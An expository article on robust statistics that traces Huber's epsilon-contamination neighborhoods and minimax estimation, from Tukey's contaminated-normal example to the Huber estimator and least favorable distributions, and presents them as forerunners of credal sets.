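# Huber's contamination neighborhoods and minimax robust statistics as forerunners of credal sets

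## How a slightly wrong model can ruin an optimal procedure

Robust statistics studies procedures that keep working when their assumptions are slightly wrong. It became a subject of its own in the early 1960s, after the American statistician John Tukey showed how badly some standard methods fail under tiny departures from their assumptions. The Swiss statistician Peter Huber then gave the problem a mathematical form. In his approach, the analyst starts with one distribution, the nominal model, forms the set of all distributions close to it, and looks for the procedure with the best worst-case performance over that set.

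### Models, estimators and tests

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, and the analyst assumes that one of them produced the data. In the usual model for repeated measurements, each reading is the true value plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The true value and σ are the unknown parameters. Fisher (1922) defined estimation as the problem of working out such parameters from a random sample. An estimator is a rule that turns any sample into a guess at a parameter. The sample mean and the sample median are both estimators of the true value.

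An estimator's guesses vary from sample to sample, and its variance is the average squared distance between those guesses and their own average. For the mean of n independent readings, the variance is σ²/n. Fisher called an estimator efficient if, in large samples, its guesses follow a normal distribution with the smallest possible standard deviation. Statisticians compare two estimators of the same quantity by the ratio of their variances, called the relative efficiency. This ratio converts into sample sizes, so an estimator half as efficient as another needs twice as many readings for the same precision.

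A hypothesis test is a rule for choosing between two accounts of the data, the null hypothesis and the alternative. It can err by rejecting the null when it is true or by keeping it when the alternative is true. The likelihood ratio is the probability (or density) of the observed data under the alternative divided by their probability (or density) under the null. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for two fully specified distributions, the best test rejects the null when this ratio is above a threshold. No other test with the same probability of wrongly rejecting the null has a smaller probability of wrongly keeping it.

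Under misspecification, when the true distribution is not among those the model allows, neither kind of optimality is guaranteed. The likelihood ratio shows how much this can matter. Suppose the null hypothesis is a normal distribution with mean 0, the alternative is one with mean 1, and both have standard deviation 1. A reading x multiplies the ratio of alternative to null by e^(x − 1/2). A reading of 0 multiplies it by about 0.61, in favor of the null. A reading of 10, perhaps from a misplaced decimal point, multiplies it by more than 13,000, and it takes nineteen readings of 0 to cancel that effect.

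### Eddington, Fisher and Tukey

The example that started the subject concerns how to measure the spread of errors. Two common measures are the root-mean-square deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the center) and the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the center). In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the second. Fisher (1920), in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation*, objected and showed that the root-mean-square deviation is more efficient for normal errors. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, puts the advantage at 12%. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference*, give the exact relative efficiency of the mean absolute deviation as 1/(π − 2) = 0.876. *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences* (2016) reports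 the reciprocal, 114%, which means that Eddington's measure needs 114 readings to match Fisher's with 100.

Fisher's calculation was correct, and for forty years it seemed to settle the matter. Tukey then changed the assumption a little. In a paper of 1960 he supposed that a fraction 1 − ε of the errors are normal with standard deviation σ and the remaining fraction ε are normal with standard deviation 3σ:

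F(x) = (1 − ε) Φ(x/σ) + ε Φ(x/(3σ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Under this model the mean absolute deviation is the more efficient of the two for every ε between 0.002 and 0.5. Two wide errors in a thousand are enough to reverse Fisher's ranking. Tukey's own figure for the crossover was 0.008. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, cites a correction by Huber to 0.0018, and Gerstenberger and Vogel calculate 0.00175, so the true value makes Tukey's point more strongly than Tukey did.

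The reversal comes from squaring the errors. The sampling variance of the root-mean-square deviation depends on the average fourth power of the errors, which is 81 times as large for an error distribution three times as wide. By Gerstenberger and Vogel's formulas, as ε rises from zero to 0.00175, the variance of the root-mean-square deviation (multiplied by the sample size, with σ = 1) rises from 0.50 to 0.59, while that of the mean absolute deviation, rescaled to estimate the same quantity, rises from 0.57 to 0.59. At ε = 0.05, Eddington's mean absolute deviation is about twice as efficient as Fisher's root-mean-square deviation.

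An analyst could hardly have noticed the contamination from the data. A thousand readings with ε = 0.002 contain on average two wide errors, and about two thirds of such errors lie within 3σ of the center, where ordinary errors lie too. Eddington had already noticed that the mean absolute deviation may do better in practice, and others had modeled errors by mixing normal distributions. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with recognizing that classical procedures can be extremely sensitive to departures from normality too small to see. Tukey argued that gross departures are easy to notice, so the practical worry should be "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality".

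### How wrong real data are

Huber puts the usual rate of gross errors, such as misreadings and copying mistakes, between 1% and 10%, well inside the range where Fisher's ranking fails, which begins at about 0.2%. Hampel had collected some of the evidence in 1973. A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% gross errors. A study of seismogram readings identified 5% with certainty and suspected another 2%. One experienced statistician regarded anything from under 1% up to 20% as usual for industrial data, and mentioned as an exception a set of about 3,000 points in which he could find no errors. These reports come from particular fields, not a survey, but they agree on the order of magnitude.

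Even without gross errors, large, high-quality samples in astronomy and geodesy have somewhat longer tails than the normal distribution. The sample mean and standard deviation would both be 100% efficient if the normal model were correct. Hampel found that the mean is 80–93% efficient, and the standard deviation only 40–83%, under the distributions that the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had fitted to such series.

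Throwing out outliers before analyzing the data is a poor substitute for a robust method, although Hampel grants that informal rejection has probably prevented many disasters and that almost any sensible rule avoids the worst. Loh points out in lecture notes that outliers can be hard to recognize without a fairly robust estimate to compare them with, that several outliers can mask one another, and that after some wrong rejections and wrong retentions the cleaned data may no longer be normal either. Extreme values can also be part of the answer. Hampel's example is average income, where large incomes are genuine and belong in the average, so a method that limits their influence would estimate something else.

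### The sample mean has no worst case

The sample mean is the most familiar estimator of all, and one line of algebra is enough to show its weakness. Let a fraction 1 − ε of the errors have variance 1, and let the remaining fraction ε have mean zero and standard deviation λ. The variance of the mean of n readings is then

[(1 − ε) + ελ²] / n.

For any fixed ε above zero, however small, the variance of the sample mean grows without limit as λ grows. With ε = 0.01, it is 1.08/n when the bad errors are three times as wide as the good ones, 1.99/n when they are ten times as wide, and about 101/n when they are a hundred times as wide. At ten times the width, one bad reading in a hundred reduces precision as much as throwing away half the sample. An analyst who knows ε but has no bound on λ therefore cannot guarantee any level of precision for the mean.

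An estimator can be protected against contamination with little loss of efficiency. In Tukey's model with ε = 0.1, according to Hampel, the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%, and the median does better. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest 6% and the highest 6% of the readings before averaging stays above about 95% for every ε from 0 to 0.1. Under exact normality, it loses a few percent relative to the optimum.

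The Gauss–Markov theorem shows, without assuming normality, that the mean is optimal among unbiased estimators that are linear in the readings. Hampel objects that linearity is far too severe a restriction. The median and the trimmed mean are not linear, so the theorem does not compare them with the mean.

### Huber's program and the game against nature

Examples of this kind show that something is wrong with optimal procedures without showing what to use instead. The program that Huber began in 1964 had three guiding ideas, which he later listed as follows:

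- Keep the optimality criterion, for instance the variance in large samples.
- Formalize small deviations from the model, for instance by ε-contamination, in which a fraction ε of the data may come from an unknown distribution.
- Find the best procedure in the minimax sense, accepting that it will be slightly less than optimal at the model itself.

Tukey's mixture fixes the shape of the bad errors, but Huber left that shape open and asked for a procedure that would cope with all the possibilities. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits him with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a parametric model to be approximately valid, filling a gap left by Fisher's theory of exact models. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) still describes ε-contamination as the standard contamination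 model.

The third step came from Abraham Wald's decision theory, which applied the theory of two-person zero-sum games to statistical problems (Wald 1949, *Statistical Decision Functions*). In the version Lyapunov describes in *Statistical game*, one player is nature, which picks the process that generates the data, and the other is the statistician, who picks a decision rule. The statistician's expected loss, called the risk, is nature's gain. A minimax procedure is a rule whose largest risk, over everything nature may pick, is as small as possible. Treating nature as an opponent is a way to compute a guarantee that holds whichever distribution in the set is the true one, and it doesn't require believing that nature is hostile.

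The dispute between Eddington and Fisher makes a small game of this kind. Let the statistician choose one of the two measures of spread, and let nature choose between exactly normal errors and errors of which 5% are three times as wide. Take as the loss the large-sample variance, multiplied by the sample size and divided by the square of the spread. The formulas of Gerstenberger and Vogel then give these losses:

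| Statistician's choice | Normal errors | 5% wide errors | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Root-mean-square deviation | 0.50 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The minimax choice is the mean absolute deviation. It loses 0.07 more than the alternative if the errors are exactly normal and 0.84 less if they are not, which is why Huber can describe robustness as a kind of insurance. The game can also be solved from nature's side. If nature had to move first, it would pick the contaminated errors, because the statistician's best reply to them still loses 0.82, against 0.50 for the best reply to normal errors. The contaminated distribution is therefore least favorable, and the best reply to it is the minimax procedure. Wald proved that the two ways of solving the game give the same value for a broad class of statistical problems, provided that the players may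 randomize. This helps in practice because, as Lyapunov notes, nature's side is often easier to solve.

Huber's game is much larger than this one. Nature may pick any contaminating distribution, at first restricted only to symmetric ones, and the statistician may pick any of a wide class of estimators. Neither measure in the table is useful in that game, because nature can make both losses infinite by choosing contamination with infinite variance.

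The game also depends on what the contamination affects. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates errors that enter the data before a decision from changes in the environment after it. Robust statistics deals with the first: the sample contains some bad readings, and the analyst wants to estimate the parameter of the clean population. Distributionally robust optimization, a younger field, deals with the second and looks for a decision that will hold up in conditions unlike those that produced the data. Blanchet and colleagues argue that a statistician who moves after the contamination can be more optimistic, because it may be possible to undo it. Huber's statistician has less room for optimism than this contrast suggests, because in Wald's game the statistician chooses a rule before any data arrive, and nature may pick the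 distribution against which that rule does worst.

Anyone who represents belief by a set of distributions (a credal set) and picks the action with the best worst-case expected utility is solving the same kind of problem Huber posed in 1964, with utility in place of variance. O'Reilly's *Frequentist statistics with imprecise probabilities*, an excerpt from a handbook on such sets, treats many concepts and results of robust statistics as highly relevant to imprecise probability in general, and to hypothesis testing in particular.

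## Contamination neighborhoods as sets of distributions

Huber's game needs an exact list of the distributions that nature may pick. For a nominal model P and a fixed fraction ε, the ε-contamination neighborhood is the set

{(1 − ε)P + εH : H any probability distribution}.

Each reading comes from P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from H. The analyst knows P and ε but not H, and cannot tell which readings came from H.

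Equivalently, a distribution Q belongs to the neighborhood exactly when Q(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A) for every event A, a description that is often easier to use. Every mixture (1 − ε)P + εH satisfies this inequality because εH(A) is never negative. Conversely, if Q satisfies it, then H = [Q − (1 − ε)P]/ε is never negative and has total mass 1, so H is a distribution and Q = (1 − ε)P + εH. Contamination can therefore add probability to any event, but it can remove at most a fraction ε of the probability P assigns to that event.

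### Upper and lower bounds

The upper probability of an event is the largest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the lower probability is the smallest. Under (1 − ε)P + εH, the event A has probability (1 − ε)P(A) + εH(A), and only H(A) is free to vary. If A contains at least one point, H can put all its mass there, which makes H(A) = 1. If A leaves out at least one point, H can put all its mass on that point instead, which makes H(A) = 0. Hence

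- upper probability of A = (1 − ε)P(A) + ε, for A nonempty;
- lower probability of A = (1 − ε)P(A), for A short of the whole space.

The gap between the lower and upper probabilities is ε for every event other than the empty set and the whole space. It matters much more for rare events than for common ones. With ε = 0.05, if P(heads) = 0.5, the probability of heads ranges from 0.475 to 0.525. If an accident has P(A) = 0.001, its probability ranges from 0.00095 to 0.05095. Contamination can therefore make the accident about 51 times as likely as it is under P, but at most 5% less likely.

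The same argument works for a numerical quantity f, such as the loss from a decision. Its expectation under a member of the set is (1 − ε)E_P[f] + εE_H[f]. The second expectation cannot exceed sup f, the least upper bound of f, and an H concentrated where f is near that bound comes as close to it as one likes. The upper expectation is therefore

(1 − ε)E_P[f] + ε sup f.

If a decision has an expected loss of 1 under P and a maximum loss of 100, its largest expected loss over the neighborhood at ε = 0.05 is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95. If f has no upper bound, its upper expectation is infinite for every ε > 0. With f(x) = x², this means that even slight contamination can make the variance of the sample mean arbitrarily large.

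### Other ways for a model to be wrong

The total-variation neighborhood contains every Q with |Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ ε for all events A. It includes the whole contamination neighborhood, where Q(A) − P(A) = ε[H(A) − P(A)] is at most ε in absolute value. The subtractive neighborhood contains every Q with Q(A) ≤ (1 + ε)P(A) for all A. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, interpret it as selective censoring, in which readings drawn from P may be withheld depending on their values, as long as at least a fraction 1/(1 + ε) of them survives. Rieder's 1977 neighborhood has two parameters, ε for contamination and δ for total variation. It reduces to the contamination neighborhood when δ is zero and to the total-variation neighborhood when ε is zero.

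The table gives the bounds for any event except the empty set and the whole space. The last column shows their values for the accident, where P(A) = 0.001, using ε = 0.05 throughout and δ = 0.01 for Rieder's set.

| Neighborhood | Upper probability | Lower probability | Range for the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | (1 − ε)P(A) + ε | (1 − ε)P(A) | 0.00095 to 0.05095 |
| Total variation | min{P(A) + ε, 1} | max{P(A) − ε, 0} | 0 to 0.051 |
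| Subtractive | min{(1 + ε)P(A), 1} | max{(1 + ε)P(A) − ε, 0} | 0 to 0.00105 |
| Rieder | min{(1 − ε)P(A) + ε + δ, 1} | max{(1 − ε)P(A) − δ, 0} | 0 to 0.06095 |

These ranges correspond to different faults in the data. Let A now be the event that an instrument shows more than 1,000 units. A clerk who misplaces decimal points produces false readings above 1,000, and both contamination and total variation allow for them. If the instrument instead saturates and shows every larger value as exactly 1,000, A never appears in the data. Contamination does not cover this fault at any ε below 1 because, as Blanchet and colleagues put it, Huber's adversary may add to the population but not subtract from it. Total variation covers it from ε = 0.001 upward, since the fault moves only a thousandth of the probability. Subtraction suits a third fault, missing readings, perhaps because the sickest patients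 left a trial. It can remove A altogether, but it makes A at most 5% more likely and never gives probability to an event that P rules out.

Kakiuchi and Kimura, in *Robust nonparametric inference for the median under a new neighborhood*, give a general form that shows how these sets are related. If the nominal distribution P has a density, every member of the neighborhood is a mixture (1 − γ)F + γK, where K is arbitrary and the density of F stays between two fixed multiples of the density of P. The contamination neighborhood is the case F = P. The total variation neighborhood removes any part of P with mass γ and replaces it with γK. The subtraction neighborhood also removes part of P, but only rescales the remainder.

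Bednarski (1981), in *On Solutions of Minimax Test Problems for Special Capacities*, had already noticed that such upper probabilities all have the form f(P(A)), where f is concave. Concavity makes them two-alternating, which the Huber–Strassen theorem assumes.

The Kolmogorov neighborhood applies to distributions on the real line and requires only that the distribution function of Q, the probability of a reading at or below t, stay within ε of that of P for every t. Loh's notes for a *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) give a one-line proof that it contains the contamination set with the same ε. It also contains the total-variation set with the same ε, because it restricts the probabilities of fewer events.

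A small Kolmogorov neighborhood can contain distributions that are far from its center in total variation. For example, rounding standard normal readings to one decimal place changes the distribution function by at most 0.02. The total-variation distance between the rounded and normal distributions is nevertheless 1, the largest possible, because the rounded readings fall on a grid to which the normal distribution gives probability zero. Since the neighborhood restricts only the distribution function, its probability bounds depend on the shape of an event as well as its probability. With P(A) = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the upper probability is 0.051 if A is a tail, 0.101 if A is an interval near the center, and 1 if A consists of ten narrow intervals spread evenly over the distribution.

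### From one reading to a whole sample

A contamination neighborhood describes the possible distributions of a single observation. Modeling a sample also requires an assumption about how contamination of one observation relates to contamination of the others, and writers use "contamination" for several different assumptions of this kind.

In Huber's version, one member Q of the neighborhood produces all the readings independently, so the number of foreign readings is random. With ε = 0.05 and 100 readings, that number averages five and exceeds five in about 38% of samples. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) treats this as a weak form of oblivious contamination, in which an adversary chooses which readings to corrupt and their new values before seeing the sample.

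Contamination may also depend on the past. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, require only that each reading's distribution, given all earlier readings, lie within total-variation distance ε of a distribution that the null hypothesis allows. This covers an instrument that drifts, or an opponent who reacts to earlier results without seeing the next one. Their test multiplies together one factor of evidence per reading, and under the null each factor has an expectation of at most 1, whatever the earlier readings were. The bound on the probability of wrongly rejecting the null therefore holds even if the analyst decides when to stop as the readings come in.

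An adaptive adversary, who inspects the finished sample and then alters up to a fraction ε of it, has more power still. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give an example where the difference matters. The readings are uniform on an unknown subset of the numbers 1 to m, and the task is to estimate the size of the subset. Repeated values help because they are rarer when the subset is larger. If an oblivious adversary deletes readings, roughly √m readings are enough. An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats, and the analyst then needs roughly m readings. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* found a smaller gap in a more standard problem, testing the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution. Some cases that take n readings under oblivious contamination take about n^(4/3) under adaptive contamination.

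Blanc and Valiant nevertheless proved that the gap is never more than polynomial in n when readings take finitely many values. In their construction, the analyst collects a much larger sample and runs the original procedure on a random part of it, so the adversary must corrupt the large sample without knowing which readings will be used. The larger sample in their theorem grows as the fourth power of n, which for n = 100 is a hundred million before other factors. It also grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values, and *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that some dependence on that number is unavoidable. It gives an example, on an infinite domain, of a class of distributions that an analyst can learn when an oblivious adversary adds readings, but cannot learn from any number of readings when the adversary is adaptive. The paper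 calls the problem somewhat contrived. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) uses the equivalence on finite domains to extend its guarantee from oblivious contamination, where the readings are independent, to adaptive contamination.

A Bayesian analyst can instead contaminate the prior distribution π of an unknown parameter, replacing π with the set of all mixtures (1 − ε)π + εH. The parameter is then drawn once, and every reading follows the model exactly, given that parameter. With 100 readings and ε = 0.05, contaminating the data spoils about five readings, while contaminating the prior spoils none and leaves doubt only about which distribution the parameter was drawn from.

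### Confidence sets, priors and larger models

A contamination neighborhood does not shrink as data arrive, unlike a confidence set, which contains the parameter values that the data have not ruled out and normally does shrink. The fraction ε describes the process that produces the data, so further data from that process are subject to the same contamination.

Two normal models with standard deviation 1 and means 0.13 apart have overlapping neighborhoods at ε = 0.05, so some distribution is a contaminated version of both. Even an unlimited sample, which would reveal that distribution exactly, could not show which mean is right. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.065 for at least one of the two means. The exact limit at this ε is 0.066 standard deviations, by the calculation in the *Short course on robust statistics*. *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), a University of Washington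 lecture, states the general rule that no procedure for estimating the mean of a normal distribution can guarantee an error smaller than the order of ε, however many corrupted readings it has.

A prior over models would attach weights to the possible contaminating distributions, and averaging with those weights would yield one contaminant and so one probability for the next reading. For the accident with P(A) = 0.001, an analyst who thinks false alarms unlikely might arrive at 0.002. The neighborhood has no weights, so it gives only the range from 0.00095 to 0.05095 and no basis for thinking 0.002 more plausible than 0.05.

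A contamination neighborhood also differs from an enlarged parametric model. Tukey's mixture adds two parameters to the ordinary model, the share of wide errors and their width, and a large enough sample can estimate both. No finite set of parameters covers every possible contaminating distribution H. It may lie entirely on one side of the center, put all its mass on a single value, or closely resemble the nominal model with a slightly different mean, so the analyst cannot fit every alternative in turn.

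### How much the choice of neighborhood matters

Bednarski found that the best worst-case tests have much the same structure for all neighborhoods generated by concave functions, and concluded that technical convenience is a good reason for choosing one of them, at least in testing. Vallinayagam and colleagues asked whether the choice affects how much data is needed. In their problem, an analyst must decide between two distributions p and q on a finite set of outcomes, each known only up to a neighborhood of size ε. The required sample size n(ε) is the smallest number of observations for which some test keeps the sum of the two worst-case error probabilities at or below 1/10. They assume that ε is at most a quarter of the total-variation distance between p and q, so the neighborhoods do not overlap.

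The results compare the sample sizes n_C, n_TV and n_S under contamination, total variation and subtraction. The sign ≲ means "at most a constant times", where the constant does not depend on p, q or ε. Any fixed δ₀ > 0 is allowed, however small, and the results involving it hold for small enough ε.

| Comparison | Result | Is the rescaling tight? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination and total variation | n_C(ε) ≲ n_TV(ε) ≲ n_C(2ε) | Yes: no factor below 2 works in general |
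| Subtraction and total variation | n_S(ε) ≲ n_TV(ε) ≲ n_S((2 + δ₀)ε) | Yes: exactly 2 fails |
| Subtraction and contamination | n_S(ε) ≲ n_C(ε) ≲ n_S((1 + δ₀)ε) | Yes: exactly 1 fails |

The contamination and subtraction neighborhoods both lie inside the total-variation neighborhood with the same ε. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that no other inclusion holds in general, whatever constant multiplies ε. For example, every distribution in a 50% contamination neighborhood gives the accident a probability of at least 0.0005, whereas a 5% total-variation neighborhood can include distributions that give it probability zero.

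Testing depends on whether the distributions in a neighborhood can neutralize the strongest evidence, which they can do in more than one way. One example from the literature, with numbers filled in, has p = (0.499, 0.5008, 0.0002) and q = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The third outcome never occurs under q, so observing it once proves p. Total variation with ε = 0.0001 can lower its probability under p to 0.0001 and raise it under q to 0.0001, so that observing it no longer favors either distribution. Contamination of the same size can only raise the probability under q, and subtraction can only lower the probability under p.

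The required sample size is, up to a constant factor, 1/Σ(√p* − √q*)², where p* and q* are the least favorable pair and the sum runs over the outcomes. With the paper's formulas for that pair, this quantity is about 1.6 million for total variation, 56,000 for contamination and 9,900 for subtraction. At about twice the ε, contamination can raise the outcome's probability under q to match that under p, and subtraction can remove the outcome from p. Both figures then rise to about 1.6 million. "5% misspecification" is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst specifies the neighborhood.

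The comparison extends to adversaries who edit the finished sample. For each of the three kinds of contamination, the sample size needed under the adaptive version at ε lies, again up to constants, between the sizes needed under the oblivious version at (1 − δ₀)ε and (1 + δ₀)ε. This is much tighter than Blanc and Valiant's general bound because it covers only the problem of choosing between two distributions and allows ε to change slightly.

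Some neighborhoods are not interchangeable with these three. If each outcome's probability must stay within a factor of 1 ± Cε of its nominal value, the third outcome cannot be removed from p or added to q. For small ε, the required sample size in the same family of examples then stays of order 1/ε for any constant C, compared with order 1/ε² under total variation.

Vallinayagam and colleagues leave open whether such comparisons hold for other statistical problems. The same factors appear exactly in Kakiuchi and Kimura's confidence interval for the median, which widens according to a single number. That number is ε for contamination and 2ε for total variation, and their formula also gives ε for subtraction. The interval depends on how many readings fall above the true median. The largest probability of such a reading is (1 + ε)/2 under contamination and subtraction, and 1/2 + ε under total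 variation.

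## Estimating a location and the least informative distribution

Huber first solved his game for the problem of estimating the center of repeated measurements. Each reading is the true value ξ plus an independent error, and the error distribution F lies in the ε-contamination neighborhood of the standard normal distribution Φ. The analyst is assumed to know the standard deviation of the good errors, which is 1. In the 1964 version, the contaminating distribution H must also be symmetric about zero, so ξ remains the center of symmetry whichever H nature chooses.

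### M-estimators

The sample mean is the number T that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the readings. Huber replaced the square by other functions. An M-estimator is a value T that minimizes

Σ ρ(xᵢ − T)

for some chosen function ρ. Taking ρ(t) = t²/2 gives the mean, and ρ(t) = |t| gives the median. Taking ρ(t) = −log f(t), where f is the density of the errors, gives the maximum likelihood estimator, the value of ξ under which the observed readings have the highest density.

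If ψ is the derivative of ρ, then T solves Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0. The function ψ describes how strongly a reading pulls on the estimate from a given distance. For the mean, the pull is proportional to the distance. For the median, ψ is −1 or +1, so all that matters is which side of the estimate a reading is on.

To find the variance of T in large samples, set ξ = 0 and suppose that T is close to it. Then ψ(xᵢ − T) is roughly ψ(xᵢ) − Tψ′(xᵢ), and solving for T gives

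T ≈ Σψ(xᵢ) / Σψ′(xᵢ).

With symmetric errors and an odd function ψ, the numerator has mean zero and variance n·E[ψ²], while the denominator is close to n·E[ψ′]. The variance of T, multiplied by n, therefore approaches

V(ψ, F) = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²,

which statisticians call the asymptotic variance. Under exact normality it is 1 for the mean. The median needs a separate argument because its ψ jumps at zero; its asymptotic variance is 1/(4f(0)²), or about 1.57 under normality. Wide errors change the ranking. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, calculates that the median overtakes the mean at about 2.6% contamination when the bad errors are five times as wide as the good ones.

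Huber used the asymptotic variance because the actual variance at a fixed sample size has no finite worst case. With probability εⁿ, all n readings come from the contaminating distribution H, and any estimate that lies between the smallest and largest readings is then contaminated too. For 100 readings and ε = 0.05 this practically never happens, but if H has long enough tails, those samples alone make the variance infinite.

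### Fisher information and the order of play

Suppose for a moment that the statistician knows F. The best possible ψ then depends on the Fisher information,

I(F) = ∫ (f′/f)² f dx,

which is the average squared slope of log f. It measures how much a single reading reveals about the center, and for the standard normal distribution it equals 1. Integration by parts turns E[ψ′] into E[ψ·(−f′/f)], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives (E[ψ′])² ≤ E[ψ²]·I(F). Hence

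V(ψ, F) ≥ 1/I(F),

with equality when ψ is proportional to −f′/f, the ψ of the maximum likelihood estimator.

If the statistician knew the distribution before choosing an estimator, the worst case would be F₀, the distribution in the set with the least Fisher information, and the statistician would use maximum likelihood for F₀. Huber proved that this estimator is also the minimax choice when the statistician must choose before knowing the distribution, provided the set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members.

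The proof follows nature as it moves away from F₀. Let F₁ be any other member of the set, let F_t = (1 − t)F₀ + tF₁, and let ψ₀ = −f₀′/f₀. At t = 0, the information I(F_t) and the reciprocal variance 1/V(ψ₀, F_t) change at exactly the same rate,

∫ (2ψ₀′ − ψ₀²)(f₁ − f₀) dx.

This rate cannot be negative, because F₀ has the least information in the set. The reciprocal variance is also convex in t, since it is the square of a linear function divided by a positive linear function. A convex function that does not fall at the start never falls afterward, so V(ψ₀, F₁) is at most V(ψ₀, F₀).

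Huber showed that the resulting estimator is the most robust even among all translation-invariant estimators, those whose value moves by c when every reading moves by c. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) uses the least information to derive lower bounds on the error of any location estimator, not just M-estimators, though these bounds leave out the bias that contamination can cause.

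### Normal in the middle, exponential in the tails

Every density in the contamination neighborhood satisfies f ≥ (1 − ε)φ, where φ is the standard normal density, so nature has a mass of ε to place where it likes. To reduce the information it must flatten the steep parts of log f. The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, nearly flat at the center and ever steeper in the tails, so the extra mass belongs in the tails. Wherever nature adds mass, the calculus of variations requires 2ψ′ − ψ² to be constant. A constant ψ satisfies this condition and corresponds to an exponential density. Joining the two parts without a kink gives

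- f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k;
- f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k.

On a logarithmic scale this is the normal parabola, continued beyond ±k by its tangent lines. The tangents lie above the parabola, so f₀ never falls below (1 − ε)φ and belongs to the neighborhood. Its total mass must be 1, which fixes k:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

The maximum likelihood estimator for f₀ is the Huber estimator. It has ψ(x) = x between −k and k, ψ(x) = k above k and ψ(x) = −k below −k. The corresponding ρ(x) is x²/2 when |x| ≤ k and k|x| − k²/2 otherwise. A reading within k of the estimate has influence proportional to its distance, as it would with the mean, and a reading further away has only as much influence as one at distance k. The estimator behaves like the mean when k is large and like the median when k is near zero.

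For the readings −1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 10, with k = 1.4, the Huber estimate is 0.25. The deviations of the four ordinary readings from 0.25 sum to −1.4, and the outlier's deviation is capped at 1.4, so the total is zero. The mean is 1.92 and the median is 0.2. If the last reading were 1,000, the Huber estimate would still be 0.25, but the mean would be almost 200.

### Checking the saddle point

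The pair (ψ, F₀) is a saddle point of the game if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. This is easy to check directly for each player.

Suppose the statistician keeps Huber's ψ while the symmetric contamination H varies. The numerator of V is (1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ²] + εE_H[ψ²], where E_H[ψ²] is at most k². The denominator is the square of (1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ′] + εE_H[ψ′], where E_H[ψ′] is at least zero. An H with all its mass outside [−k, k] reaches both bounds. The contamination in F₀ has all its mass there, because f₀ equals (1 − ε)φ on [−k, k]. No other symmetric contamination therefore gives a larger variance.

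Now suppose the distribution is fixed at F₀ and the statistician varies ψ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, no choice of ψ has a variance below 1/I(F₀), and Huber's ψ attains this value because it equals −f₀′/f₀. The two parts together also confirm that F₀ has the least information, since 1/I(F) ≤ V(ψ, F) ≤ 1/I(F₀) for Huber's ψ and any F in the set.

For this distribution I(F₀) = (1 − ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k)), so the worst variance can be calculated from k. The table compares the Huber estimator with the median, whose worst asymptotic variance over the same set is π/(2(1 − ε)²). The mean has variance 1 under exact normality, but its variance over the set has no finite upper bound.

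| ε | k | Huber estimator, exact normality | Huber estimator, worst case | Median, worst case |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 1.945 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| 0.05 | 1.398 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 0.10 | 1.140 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.94 |

At ε = 0.05, the analyst accepts about 5% more variance if the errors are exactly normal, in exchange for a variance at most 26% above the ideal under any symmetric contamination. The increase under normality is small because the estimator treats readings within 1.4 standard deviations of the center just as the mean does, and about 84% of normal errors fall in that range.

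*Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel’s Problem)* (2015), a set of course notes from the University of British Columbia, splits the worst variance into two parts:

V(ψ, Φ)/(1 − ε) + εγ²/(1 − ε)²,

where γ is the largest value of ψ divided by E_Φ[ψ′]. At ε = 0.05 the parts are 1.10 and 0.15. The quantity γ measures how far a tiny amount of contamination can move the estimate relative to its size (the subject of Hampel's influence functions), and for the mean it is infinite. Hampel posed a different problem, minimizing the variance at the normal model subject to a limit on γ, and the same family of ψ solves it. The course notes find deep statistical meaning only in Hampel's version and call Huber's "just a nice mathematical elaboration". That judgment seems too harsh, since Huber's version supplies a guarantee at a stated ε, but the agreement does show that the shape of ψ does not depend on one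 particular criterion.

### Why the tails are so light

Huber was surprised by F₀ because he had expected much heavier tails. Its exponential tails are heavier than normal ones but still fall off quickly. At ε = 0.05, about three fifths of the contaminating mass lies within three standard deviations of the center, and less than 3% lies beyond five.

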